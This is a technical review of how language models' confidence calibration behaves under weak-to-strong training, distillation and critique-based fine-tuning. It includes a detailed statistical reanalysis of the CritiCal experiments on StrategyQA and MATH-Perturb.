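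Each assumption is strong. If the region has no dents (a convex set), any blend of two available predictors is also available. This holds when researchers adjust only the last layer of a network, but not when they adjust all of it. If the region contains the truth, the learner could be perfect given the right labels. Yao and colleagues' version also requires a training objective that reverses the roles of judge and learner in the divergence above. It further assumes that a model's outputs over all possible inputs add up to one, which is not true of ordinary classifiers. On artificial data from randomly generated networks, the improvement was close to the disagreement, even with the usual objective and when the learner could not represent the truth exactly. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) later derived similar inequalities without either assumption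 about the region, but they guarantee a gain only if the learner comes close to a certain average over possible judges.

Calibration can get worse even where the guarantee holds, as it did for the learner that averaged the relabelled judge's reports. Its Brier score was 0.01 lower than the judge's, which equals the squared distance between the two, as the theorem requires. However, its calibration score was 0.01, while the judge's was 0.

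The theorem implies that a learner able to fit everything the judge does gains nothing, because the gain comes from disagreement with the judge, and training reduces that disagreement. A learner benefits from being unable to reproduce the judge's errors. In an analysis of linear models, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that such a learner can filter out much of the judge's noise. It also shows that anything the judge is structurally unable to represent limits how well the learner can do, even when the learner could have represented it.

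### Larger learners with worse calibration

Yao and colleagues then trained real models to tell which of two responses to a prompt people had preferred as the more harmless. They divided the data into three sets of 4,000 examples, one for training the judges on people's preferences, one for the judges to label and one for testing. They used GPT-2 in four sizes and Pythia in four sizes from 70 million to one billion parameters. Every judge gave probabilities, not just its choice.

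Larger learners tended to have higher ECE. Pythia-70M, the smallest model in its family, had the lowest accuracy (92.45%) and the lowest ECE (0.049). So the learners it supervised became more accurate but less well calibrated than their judge. When Yao and colleagues kept the learner the same and used larger judges, the learner's accuracy rose steadily, but its ECE fell and then rose.

When the learners were trained for longer, with the smallest model of each family as judge, their accuracy and ECE both fell towards the judge's values. One learner, GPT-2-XL, ended up less accurate than its judge. The lower ECE means calibration improved, but only because the judge was better calibrated than the learners.

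These results come from one task with small, old models. The judges had trained on real preferences, which left them few systematic errors for a learner to correct, and an ECE of 0.049 is hard to improve on. The results are therefore weak evidence about learners whose judges are badly miscalibrated, but they refute any general rule that a capable learner ends up better calibrated than its judge.

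The pull towards the judge also appears at a much larger scale. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), using another model's predictions as labels. When the learner was larger than the judge, it could predict real text better than the judge, but with enough training data this advantage shrank until the learner performed just like the judge. Their measure, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule like the Brier score, so it covers calibration and information together. Their explanation is that a larger model can represent whatever function the judge computes, and does so once it has seen enough examples.

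*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that judges smaller and less trained than the learner still improved it, as long as training mixed the judge's predictions with the actual next tokens from real text in suitable proportions. Those tokens are outcomes, so the learner does not depend on its judge alone.

### Borrowing calibration from a weaker model

If the weaker model is often better calibrated, its confidence may be useful even when its answers are poor. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Companies turn a model that has only learned to predict text (the *base* model) into an assistant (the *instruct* model) by further training, which usually makes it more accurate but overconfident. Kong and colleagues use the base model's confidence to fit a rule that adjusts the instruct model's probabilities. Fitting the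 rule requires both models' answers to the same questions but no outcomes, and the fitted rule works without the base model.

Their example shows how two sets of forecasts can reveal an error. In half of all cases, one forecaster gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling, and in the other half a 70% chance. A second forecaster always says 50% and is known to be calibrated. Because the second forecaster is calibrated, the investment must double half the time, so the first forecaster's average of 40% is too low. Raising both of the first forecaster's probabilities by ten points, to 20% and 80%, is the smallest change that removes the contradiction, and it lowers the Brier score by 0.01 whatever the true frequencies in the two halves are.

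Kong and colleagues prove that a correction that guarantees improvement exists exactly when the two sets of forecasts cannot both be calibrated. If both could be calibrated, the forecasts don't show which is wrong. The guarantee assumes a calibrated judge. If the judge is imperfectly calibrated, the guarantee holds only if the contradiction between the models is large enough relative to the judge's calibration error.

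The experiments tested three pairs of models with about eight billion parameters each on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results for MMLU-Redux and CommonsenseQA.

| Model | Questions | ECE of base model (judge) | ECE of instruct model | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 |
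| Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 | CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3 | MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 |
| Ministral 3 | CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 |

The correction reduced the ECE by more than 40% in all six cases and left accuracy almost unchanged. It did better in three cases than temperature scaling, a standard one-parameter recalibration method that Kong and colleagues fitted to correct answers. The corrected model came close to its judge with Qwen3 but remained far worse than its judge with Llama.

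In these six cases, the learner ended up better calibrated than the judge only with Ministral. The judge's errors may partly cancel when the method pools many questions, but Kong and colleagues do not test this. On MMLU-Redux, the corrected model's confidence matched its accuracy better on average than the base model's did, but its Brier score was worse (0.148 against 0.128), even though it was right more often (80.5% against 75.7%). If each model had always given its own accuracy as its confidence, the corrected model would have scored 0.157 and the base model 0.184. The base model's confidence was therefore much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the corrected model had both better calibration and a better Brier score (0.178 against 0.195).

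### Full probabilities or only the top choice

What a learner learns from its judge also depends on how much of the judge's output it is trained on. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. It can use the judge's probabilities for every possible answer, or only the answer to which the judge assigns the highest probability.

Busbridge and colleagues compared learners trained on a judge's full probabilities with learners trained only on its top choice. The judges were very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.4% to 0.6% on real text. Learners with 198 million parameters were also well calibrated when trained on the full probabilities. Those trained only on the top choice were overconfident, though less so when the judge was larger.

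Suppose the next word in a text is "blue" 60% of the time, "grey" 30% and "dark" 10%, and a calibrated judge assigns those probabilities. A learner trained on all three probabilities can reproduce them, but one trained only on the judge's top choice sees "blue" every time. It learns to predict "blue" with certainty and is wrong in 40% of cases, because the top choice doesn't include the judge's uncertainty. Larger judges harm the learner's calibration less because their top choice is right more often.

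Learners trained on the judge's top choice were calibrated about what the judge would choose, but in Busbridge and colleagues' terms, the top choice is not an unbiased estimate of the real text. Drawing one word at random according to the judge's probabilities would avoid the problem, since "blue" would then appear in 60% of the labels, as it does in the text.

These learners inherited good calibration from models that had learned from real text, in which every next word is an outcome, so none of them corrected its judge. The evidence that a learner can improve on a miscalibrated judge comes from image recognition. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes distillation with *mixup*, a technique that blends pairs of training images. A learner whose judge was accurate but overconfident became better calibrated than the judge and no less accurate, while a learner with a strong, well-calibrated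 judge (ConvNeXt-Large) closely matched it. The paper attributes the correction to mixup, which limits how sharply a learner can fit its labels, so the improvement came from the training method rather than from anything the judge supplied.

One can also recalibrate the judge before training the learner. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that image classifiers were more accurate when they learned from better calibrated judges, and that recalibrating a judge with a single number helped. These findings concern the learner's accuracy, not its calibration.

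### A judge that has seen the answer

In all these experiments, the judge and the learner had the same information about each question, but many companies now train language models with a judge that knows more. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes an answer and the judge gives, at each step, the probability of every possible next token. The judge is often the same model given extra information, such as the correct solution, an expert's demonstration or feedback from a program that checked the answer. This works well for teaching a model to solve problems, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that it is a bad way to teach confidence.

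The difficulty arises when the learner also has to write down how confident it is, because the training then applies to that figure as well as to the reasoning. A judge that can see the correct solution can reasonably be almost certain, so it favours a figure near 100%. The learner is trained to write the same figure, even though in use it will have only the question. If it solves a problem four times out of ten on its own, it should write 40%.

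Zhang and colleagues support this with three propositions. The first is that the learner cannot reproduce the judge's chance of success, because that chance depends on information the learner does not have. The best it can do is average over the hints the judge might have received. The second is that the judge's reasoning varies less when the judge has information about where it should end. A learner that imitates this reasoning loses some of its natural variety and appears more certain than it is. The third is that the average over hints is systematically too high, because researchers choose hints that help. If the hints were a fair sample, with misleading ones in due proportion, their effects would average out and leave exactly the learner's own chance of success.

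The remedy separates the two lessons. The learner answers each training question several times, and a program marks the answers. The share marked correct replaces the confidence figure, both in the learner's text and in the information given to the judge. The rest of the training stays the same. Eight answers per question were enough. A success rate from eight attempts has a typical error of about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but it is unbiased, so the errors average out over many questions.

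The following table gives results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, before training, after ordinary distillation by a method called SDFT, and after distillation with the remedy. The last column gives the Brier score the model would get if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence (points) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
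|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | None | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 0.587 | 0.559 | 0.214 |
| Science questions | Ordinary | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.250 |
| Science questions | With remedy | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Use of software tools | None | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.228 |
| Use of software tools | Ordinary | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 | 0.321 | 0.320 | 0.219 |
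| Use of software tools | With remedy | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.208 |

Zhang and colleagues tested two methods of distillation on two models and two tasks, and overconfidence fell in all eight cases, although they write that ordinary distillation makes it worse. Mean confidence rose in every case, as the explanation predicts, but accuracy rose by more. The models were also severely overconfident before this training, so a judge with extra information cannot be the only cause of their overconfidence.

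A better argument against ordinary distillation is that the model's confidence stops indicating whether its answers are right. After distillation, Qwen3-8B was nearly 100% confident in almost everything it did with software tools. Its Brier score was 0.320, about the same as the 0.324 it would have scored with complete confidence every time. The chance that a right answer received strictly more confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as failures, fell from 0.396 to 0.085. This was the most extreme result, though, and the same measure improved in six of the eight cases. Across versions of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, confidence stayed close to 100% after ordinary distillation, however accurate the model was.

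The remedy worked much better than ordinary distillation, without a meaningful loss of accuracy. However, its most striking result, an overconfidence of −0.7 points, makes the model look better calibrated than it was. The ECE in the same row is 0.228, so the model was still too confident at some confidence levels and not confident enough at others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. Its Brier score was worse than it would have been if the model had given every answer the same confidence. The same was true in three of the four cases with SDFT. With the other method, SDPO, the corrected models scored better than constant confidence in all four cases, so they had learned something about which of their answers to doubt.

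With this remedy, the judge still teaches the learner how to solve problems, but the learner's confidence is trained on whether its own answers are correct, rather than whether the judge's are. That requires a reliable way to mark answers. For open-ended questions without one, Zhang and colleagues suggest an estimate based on how consistent the learner's answers are, with the judge as an anchor. Using the judge this way lets its errors affect the learner's confidence again.

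The improvement transfers only partly to a new subject. After training with the remedy on software tools alone, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.358 on a chemistry test, compared with 0.599 after ordinary distillation. Further training on chemistry, with the model's own success rates in that subject as the target, lowered its ECE on the test to 0.126.

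## The experiment with written critiques

Zhang and colleagues corrected each learner's confidence with a number, the share of its own attempts that were correct. A judge can also use words to correct confidence. In *CritiCal*, published in October 2025, Zong and colleagues had GPT-4o write critiques of the confidence that smaller models stated, then trained those models on the critiques. They reported that one learner ended up better calibrated than GPT-4o.

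### How the training works

The learner answers 2,000 training questions and states its confidence in each answer as a percentage. GPT-4o receives the question, the correct answer and the learner's full response, along with a list of relevant facts if the dataset supplies one. It must judge whether the confidence is appropriate, too high or too low, and explain why, taking into account the strength of the learner's reasoning. Zong and colleagues then train the learner to write GPT-4o's critique from the question and its own response.

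The prompt for GPT-4o includes the rule that, for wrong answers, "the confidence percentage should be low". The outcome therefore affects almost every critique of a wrong answer, however GPT-4o rates the reasoning. Under this rule, GPT-4o should criticize 90% confidence as too high whenever the answer is wrong, even if the learner is perfectly calibrated.

The learner practises assessing confidence figures but never stating better ones. In the tests, it answers questions and gives its confidence as before, so any improvement has to carry over from assessing figures to stating them.

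In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had already found that training a model to write critiques can improve its answers. They had GPT-4o critique 50,000 existing solutions, mostly to mathematical questions, and trained models to reproduce the critiques. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests rose from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training the same model on GPT-4o's own solutions raised it only to 50.4%. GPT-4o had no answer key, and about a fifth of the 50 critiques the researchers checked by hand contained mistakes. They did not measure calibration, but a gain in accuracy like this one can by itself lower a model's ECE.

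### The alternatives and the tests

Zong and colleagues compared critiques with two simpler kinds of training. One teaches the learner to state 100% confidence when its answer was right and 0% when it was wrong. The other uses 80% and 20%. Both use the correct answers, as the critiques do.

They also tried *self-critique*, which involves no training. The model rereads the question and its earlier responses, looks for ambiguities and missed steps, and gives a new answer and a new confidence. It can repeat this for several rounds, but it never sees the correct answer. Across six sets of questions and several models, self-critique helped more with mathematics than with facts, but did not reliably help with either. It did not help the learner in the main result, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its ECE rose from 0.261 to 0.278 on one test and from 0.480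 to 0.516 on another, and hardly changed on a third.

Other researchers have had similar results. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had two small models repeatedly criticise and revise their answers to questions in 57 subjects. The models became more overconfident as the rounds went on. Recalibrating them after every round worked best, but that requires data on whether answers were correct. Wang, Yue and Chen tried self-critique on a model they had already trained on GPT-4o's critiques. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 78.8% to 77.2% when it checked its answer once, and to 77.9% when it could try up to eight times. It missed errors and rejected correct solutions.

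Zong and colleagues tested the trained learners on three sets of questions. ComparisonQA has questions about single facts. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced StrategyQA, reports that most of the questions take at least three steps, about two of which involve finding outside knowledge. The answers are split roughly evenly between yes and no, so guessing would score about 50%.

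The third set, *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025), contains two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. Both are worded much like the original, but the original's method solves only the simple version, not the hard one. In one original problem, the task is to find the chance that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a particular order and each speaker must be sitting next to the previous one, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in only half of 20 attempts, and some of its mistakes came from solving the original problem instead. Such problems are a good test of confidence because they look familiar, which is a poor reason for a model to be confident.

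### The headline result

The table gives the results on MATH-Perturb when the models stated their confidence in their answers.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 44.5% | 0.526 | 0.683 |
| DeepSeek learner before training | 65.1% | 0.480 | 0.274 |
| After self-critique | 65.1% | 0.516 | 0.271 |
| Trained on 0% and 100% | 66.5% | 0.487 | 0.270 |
| Trained on 20% and 80% | 65.7% | 0.467 | 0.301 |
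| Trained on critiques | 69.1% | 0.432 | 0.328 |

The learner's ECE was already 0.046 lower than GPT-4o's before training, as Zong and colleagues acknowledge, and training on critiques widened the gap to 0.094. But both models were poorly calibrated, even after the learner's training. For comparison, one model in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained with rewards based on outcomes, had an ECE of 0.046 and an accuracy of 72% on another mathematics test.

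The learner was also much more accurate than GPT-4o, which makes its ECE look better. If it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, its ECE would have been 0.31, well below the 0.432 it achieved. The other learner, Qwen2.5-7B, was less accurate than GPT-4o and did not become better calibrated. After training on critiques, it was right 40.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.588.

GPT-4o's reported ECE may be too high. Zong and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly. Huang, Guo and colleagues used a program that also accepts equivalent mathematical expressions, and in their results GPT-4o's accuracy averages 50.7% over all the altered problems, compared with 44.5% under exact matching. Differences in the prompt may explain some of this gap. But if exact matching wrongly rejected 6% of GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o was overconfident throughout,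 its true ECE would be about 0.46. Exact matching may also have rejected correct answers from the learner, so the size of its real lead is unclear.

### An ECE too high for overconfidence

The calculations from here on use Zong and colleagues' published figures but are not theirs.

The DeepSeek learner's ECE before training is too high for overconfidence alone to explain. At 65% accuracy, a learner that was completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of only 0.35. The remaining 0.13 must come from groups of answers in which the learner was underconfident. After training, overconfidence could account for at most 0.31 of the 0.432, which leaves at least 0.12 from underconfidence. Training therefore did little to reduce the part of the error that overconfidence cannot explain.

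The learner's AUROC is just as strange. It was 0.274 before training and 0.328 afterwards, both well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so the learner tended to give lower confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.683, but reversing the untrained learner's ranking would have given 0.726. It is hard to see why a model's confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones this well but in the wrong direction.

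A scoring problem could explain the high ECE and low AUROC on mathematics. The scoring program may have counted some correct responses as 0% confident because it couldn't read a confidence figure in them, or the model may have sometimes written "0.95" where the program expected a percentage. The published averages cannot confirm either possibility, but a plot of accuracy at each confidence level would reveal it. Until someone checks, the mathematics results are weak evidence about how well the learner could judge its own reliability.

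### Accuracy and ECE side by side

The StrategyQA figures are more plausible. Critiques lowered the DeepSeek learner's ECE from 0.261 to 0.176, its largest improvement from critiques on any test, but this was still worse than GPT-4o's 0.103.

The learner also answered more questions correctly. The next table shows how much accuracy, ECE and AUROC changed with training on critiques. Accuracy is given as a fraction so that it can be compared with ECE.

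| Questions | What the learner stated | Change in accuracy | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComparisonQA | Confidence | +0.002 | +0.007 | −0.018 |
| StrategyQA | Confidence | +0.083 | −0.085 | +0.071 |
| MATH-Perturb | Confidence | +0.041 | −0.048 | +0.054 |
| MATH-Perturb | Uncertainty | +0.053 | −0.068 | +0.077 |

(In the last row, the learner stated how uncertain it was about the question instead of how confident it was in its answer. Zong and colleagues found that this works better for open-ended questions, and that confidence works better for multiple-choice ones.)

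Where accuracy rose, ECE fell by a similar amount, and where accuracy stayed the same, so did ECE. On StrategyQA the two changes were almost identical in size, as we would expect if the learner's answers improved but its stated confidence did not change.

One can estimate that confidence, because accuracy and ECE add up to mean confidence when a model is overconfident at every level.

| DeepSeek learner on StrategyQA | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence | AUROC |
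|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.5% | 0.261 | 84.6% | 0.559 |
| After self-critique | 57.6% | 0.278 | 85.4% | 0.541 |
| Trained on 0% and 100% | 61.1% | 0.242 | 85.3% | 0.509 |
| Trained on 20% and 80% | 61.1% | 0.235 | 84.6% | 0.597 |
| Trained on critiques | 66.8% | 0.176 | 84.4% | 0.630 |

The estimate stays within one percentage point in all five rows. It is an upper limit, because mean confidence would be lower if the learner was underconfident at some levels. With that qualification, the critiques do not seem to have made the learner less confident on average. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrowed as its accuracy rose, although the critiques were meant to narrow it by lowering its confidence.

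Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern on MATH-Perturb. Zong and colleagues report 12 results for it after training, covering three kinds of training, two sources of training questions and both ways of asking for confidence. In all 12, accuracy and ECE add up to between 97% and 103%. For a model that always claims certainty, they add up to exactly 100%. Qwen was therefore about as badly calibrated as if it had always claimed certainty, and nearly all the differences in its ECE match differences in its accuracy.

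AUROC is the better evidence that the learner gained something besides accuracy, because it does not automatically rise when a model answers more questions correctly. On StrategyQA, it rose from 0.559 to 0.630. The learner was still overconfident overall, but it apparently became somewhat better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

### How many questions

The number of questions in each test can be roughly estimated from the accuracies. All the StrategyQA accuracies in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 229. If the test had 229 questions, the learner got 134 right before training and 153 after training on critiques.

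With 229 questions, an accuracy of about 65% has a standard error of about 0.03. An overconfident model's ECE has a similar standard error if its confidence varies little, because the ECE is then a nearly fixed number minus the accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) provides a direct check. It repeatedly drew random samples from 771 test sentences and calculated another DeepSeek model's ECE on each. With 250 sentences per sample, the ECE had a standard deviation of 0.015. That is somewhat too small, because samples that each contain a third of the sentences overlap a good deal. Correcting for the overlap gives 0.019. In Zong and colleagues' tests, the standard error is therefore probably between 0.02 and 0.03 for a single ECE, and between 0.03 and 0.045 for the difference between two independent ECEs.

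The fall of 0.085 on StrategyQA is between about two and three standard errors. The learner answered the same questions both times, which makes the comparison more precise than this suggests. Its net gain of 19 correct answers would be statistically significant unless more than 94 of the 229 answers had changed between right and wrong. So the gain in accuracy is probably real, at least for this one trained model. Training it again from a different random starting point might give a different result, and none of these error estimates allows for that. The rise of 0.071 in AUROC is less certain, because an AUROC measured on so few questions has a standard error of about 0.04. GPT-4o's lead of 0.073 in ECE on StrategyQA is also only about two standard errors.

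A further problem with the comparison on MATH-Perturb is that Zong and colleagues seem to have tested the untrained learner on all 558 questions but the trained learners on only 230 of them. The trained learners' accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 230, such as 159 for the learner trained on critiques. The untrained learner's 65.05% doesn't, but it matches 363 out of 558. According to Huang, Guo and colleagues, the two versions of their 279 problems make 558 questions. Of these, 230 derive from the test portion of an older collection called MATH, and the rest from its training portion. Zong and colleagues may have tested the trained learners only on the 230 to avoid questions that resembled the training material.

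If so, the fall in ECE from 0.480 to 0.432 compares results on different sets of questions. The choice of questions affects some models more than others. In Huang, Guo and colleagues' results, accuracy is lower on the 230 questions than on all 558 by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 3.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The DeepSeek learner's accuracy rose by 4.1 points. Even if the questions were the same, a change of 0.048 in ECE would be too small to distinguish from chance on 230 questions, particularly as they come in pairs based on the same problem.

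*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It proves that how precisely calibration error can be measured depends on (*Lε*/*n*)^(1/3), where *n* is the number of test questions, *ε* is the model's error rate and *L* limits how sharply its miscalibration can change from one confidence level to the next. With *L* = 1, an error rate of 31% and 230 questions, the result is about 0.11. Wang recommends treating smaller differences as ties, and every difference between the DeepSeek learner and GPT-4o would then count as one. That is probably too strict here. The formula describes the worst case and leaves out a constant factor, and simple overconfidence is easier to detect than the irregular errors the formula allows for.

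### The case for critiques

The comparison between critiques and numerical targets is more favourable to Zong and colleagues. All the trained learners answered the same 230 mathematics questions, and all the training methods used the correct answers. Training on critiques gave the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC for both learners, whether they stated confidence or uncertainty. Higher accuracy does not fully explain these results. When Qwen stated its confidence, the version trained on critiques had a lower ECE than the one trained on targets of 0% and 100% (0.588 against 0.617), even though it was slightly less accurate (40.0% against 41.3%).

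Zong and colleagues also trained learners on StrategyQA and tested them on MATH-Perturb to see whether the training carried over to a different subject. The table gives the results for stated confidence. The first column of ECEs is for learners trained on mathematics, and the rest are for learners trained on StrategyQA.

| Learner | Training target | ECE, trained on mathematics | ECE, trained on StrategyQA | Accuracy | AUROC |
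|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0% and 100% | 0.617 | 0.610 | 37.8% | 0.542 |
| Qwen | 20% and 80% | 0.611 | 0.625 | 36.1% | 0.578 |
| Qwen | Critiques | 0.588 | 0.571 | 42.2% | 0.593 |
| DeepSeek | 0% and 100% | 0.487 | 0.493 | 64.8% | 0.266 |
| DeepSeek | 20% and 80% | 0.467 | 0.476 | 65.2% | 0.276 |
| DeepSeek | Critiques | 0.432 | 0.434 | 69.1% | 0.350 |

Training on critiques of answers to yes-or-no factual questions worked about as well for mathematics as training on critiques of mathematics. Including the results for stated uncertainty, eight comparisons test critiques against numerical training on the new subject. In all eight, critiques gave a lower ECE, higher accuracy and a higher AUROC. ECE was lower by 0.050 on average. Accuracy was higher by an average of 3.2 percentage points, so better answers could account for roughly 0.03 of the difference in ECE. AUROC was higher by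 between 0.015 and 0.084. The comparisons involve only four learners trained on critiques and the same 230 questions, so they are not independent, but their agreement is better evidence than any one of them.

The numerical alternatives were weak, though. Suppose a learner is right on 70% of a certain kind of question. Under the 0% and 100% method, it should write "100%" after seven answers in ten and "0%" after the other three. If it learns this perfectly and then writes whichever figure is more likely, it will claim 100% every time. If it chooses at random in the right proportions, it will write a mixture of 100% and 0%. Either way, it never writes 70%. The targets of 20% and 80% have the same fault on a smaller scale. A fairer alternative would use the learner's success rate over several attempts, which gave Zhang and colleagues much larger reductions in ECE. The experiment shows that critiques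 worked better than two crude ways of turning outcomes into numbers, but it leaves open whether they would work better than a good one.

The exact form of training on critiques seems to matter little. Zong and colleagues also tried a method that shows the learner GPT-4o's critique as a good example and the learner's own self-critique as a bad one. For stated confidence on StrategyQA it gave an ECE of 0.181, against 0.179 with ordinary training. (The corresponding result for stated uncertainty is probably a copying error, since all three of its figures are identical to those for ComparisonQA and its accuracy is not a whole number of answers out of 229.)

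### From averaging forecasts to averaging critiques

A learner can pool many critiques of similar answers, much as the averaging learner pooled a noisy judge's forecasts. But a critique gives the direction of an error instead of a probability.

Suppose again that the learner is right on 70% of some kind of question and always states 90%. In every hundred critiques, a judge with the answer key says the 90% is too high in 30 and about right, or even too low, in the other 70. The 70% figure is in the proportions of the critiques taken together, not in any single critique.

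Whether the learner can extract that figure depends on how strongly each critique moves its confidence. Let *c* be its confidence and *f* the frequency with which it is right. If a right answer raises its confidence in proportion to 1 − *c*, and a wrong answer lowers it in proportion to *c*, the average movement is proportional to

*f*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *f*)*c* = *f* − *c*,

which is zero when *c* equals *f*. The learner then settles at 70%. But if every critique moves its confidence by the same amount, 70 upward movements outweigh 30 downward ones, and its confidence climbs to 100%. If the judge objects only to wrong answers and never asks for more confidence, the confidence sinks towards zero. A learner therefore needs to know how wrong its confidence was as well as in which direction. GPT-4o's prompt asks only for the direction and an explanation, so the learner has to infer the size of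 the error from the wording.

Averaging "too high" and "too low" therefore does not guarantee the correct probability, as averaging outcomes or unbiased forecasts does in the long run.

Critiques can also contain both noise and systematic error. A learner that sees many examples will average out noise, such as GPT-4o praising a line of reasoning one day and criticising it the next. But if GPT-4o's critiques always rate long, orderly explanations as reliable, the learner will learn to do the same. The answer key limits this damage when an answer is wrong, because the critique then has to recommend low confidence however orderly the explanation is.

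A learner can also respond to critiques by lowering its confidence in everything, much as Turner and colleagues' multiplier of 0.497 adjusted for events that seldom happened. This can occur if most of its training answers are wrong, because most critiques will then be that its confidence was too high. Lowering its confidence would improve its ECE on similar questions without teaching it which answers to doubt, and would make it underconfident on easier questions. The estimated mean confidence on StrategyQA suggests that this did not happen there.

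### Three explanations and their predictions

Apart from the effect of better answers, critiques could improve a learner's calibration in three ways. The learner could average out the noise in GPT-4o's critiques. It could learn whether its answers were right, which GPT-4o passes on from the answer key. Or it could already have some sense of when it is right and learn from the critiques to express it. These explanations predict different results if someone changes the experiment.

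| Change to the experiment | If the learner averages out noise | If the answer key supplies the gain | If the learner uses its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many more critiques of similar answers | The gain keeps growing | The gain keeps growing as chance results average out | The gain soon levels off |
| A weaker judge that has the answers | More critiques are needed for the same gain | Little changes | Little changes |
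| A judge without the answers | The gain remains, except where the judge repeats an error | Most of the gain disappears | Much of the gain remains |
| Tests on a new subject | Little of the gain carries over | Only a general rise or fall in confidence carries over | The gain carries over |

Of the possible explanations, noise averaging fits this experiment worst. It requires a judge whose critiques are right on average but vary from case to case, whereas GPT-4o's critiques rest on an answer key that is almost always correct. They vary mostly because the learner is right on some questions and wrong on others, which is information about the learner and not an error by GPT-4o. Averaging also works by pooling similar cases, so it does not easily explain why the training carried over to mathematics. Critiques of answers about history and geography contain little information about which algebra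 problems the learner will get wrong.

The answer key must matter to some extent, because GPT-4o's instructions tie its assessment to the outcome. It is also the simplest explanation for how a judge with an ECE of 0.526 could teach calibration at all. GPT-4o only had to compare the learner's answer with the correct one, so its poor sense of its own reliability hardly mattered. The learner copies GPT-4o's opinion of the learner's confidence, not GPT-4o's confidence in the correct solution, so giving GPT-4o the answer key does not create the problem that Zhang and colleagues found in distillation. But if outcomes alone explained the result, the learner's mean confidence on StrategyQA should have moved towards its accuracy, and it apparently did not.

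The transfer to mathematics and the rise in AUROC are best explained by the learner drawing on its own knowledge. *EpiCaR* (2026) offers some independent support. It trains models to evaluate their own answers while they learn to reason better, and this improved both their accuracy and their calibration, especially in models with at least three billion parameters. The improvement carried over to new mathematics questions and to programming. If a model can learn to judge itself this way, critiques might work mainly by giving it practice in looking for weaknesses in its reasoning, and the judge's particular opinions might matter less. However, the DeepSeek learner's AUROC on mathematics stayed below 0.5, so its stated confidence was not a usable expression of whatever it knew about its answers.

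A simpler explanation, which requires none of the three, is that critiques taught the learner to reason better, as they did in Wang, Yue and Chen's experiment, and its ECE fell because it made fewer mistakes. This explains most of the fall in ECE on StrategyQA and nearly all of the differences among the versions of Qwen. It does not explain the consistent advantage in AUROC, which more likely came from the learner's own knowledge and the answer key.

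### The missing control

Zong and colleagues could best separate these explanations by having GPT-4o critique the same 2,000 responses without the correct answers, the supporting facts or the rule about wrong answers, then training a second learner on those critiques. If the second learner did about as well as the first, the answer key would not be essential. If it did no better than the untrained model, the original result would mostly show that outcomes improve calibration, which nobody disputes.

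Wang, Yue and Chen have shown that GPT-4o's critiques can improve accuracy without an answer key. The critiques' effect on confidence is harder to predict. Wang proves that no judge can reliably measure a model's calibration error from questions and answers alone, because a calibrated model and a badly calibrated one could produce the same text. The proof assumes that nothing in the text reveals whether an answer is right, which is too pessimistic for a judge that can solve some of the questions. But GPT-4o solved only 44.5% of the MATH-Perturb questions, while the learner solved 65% before any training, so without the key GPT-4o would often have been assessing solutions to problems it could not solve.

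The judge's mistakes would then distort the learner's confidence, and more critiques would not correct this. Suppose a judge mismarks 24% of answers, as Qwen3-8B did without reference answers in *VerifyBench*, and is equally likely to mismark right and wrong answers. A learner that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.24), so critiques based on those marks would make it underconfident. If the judge instead passed every right answer and half of the wrong ones, the learner would appear to be right 85% of the time and would stay overconfident.

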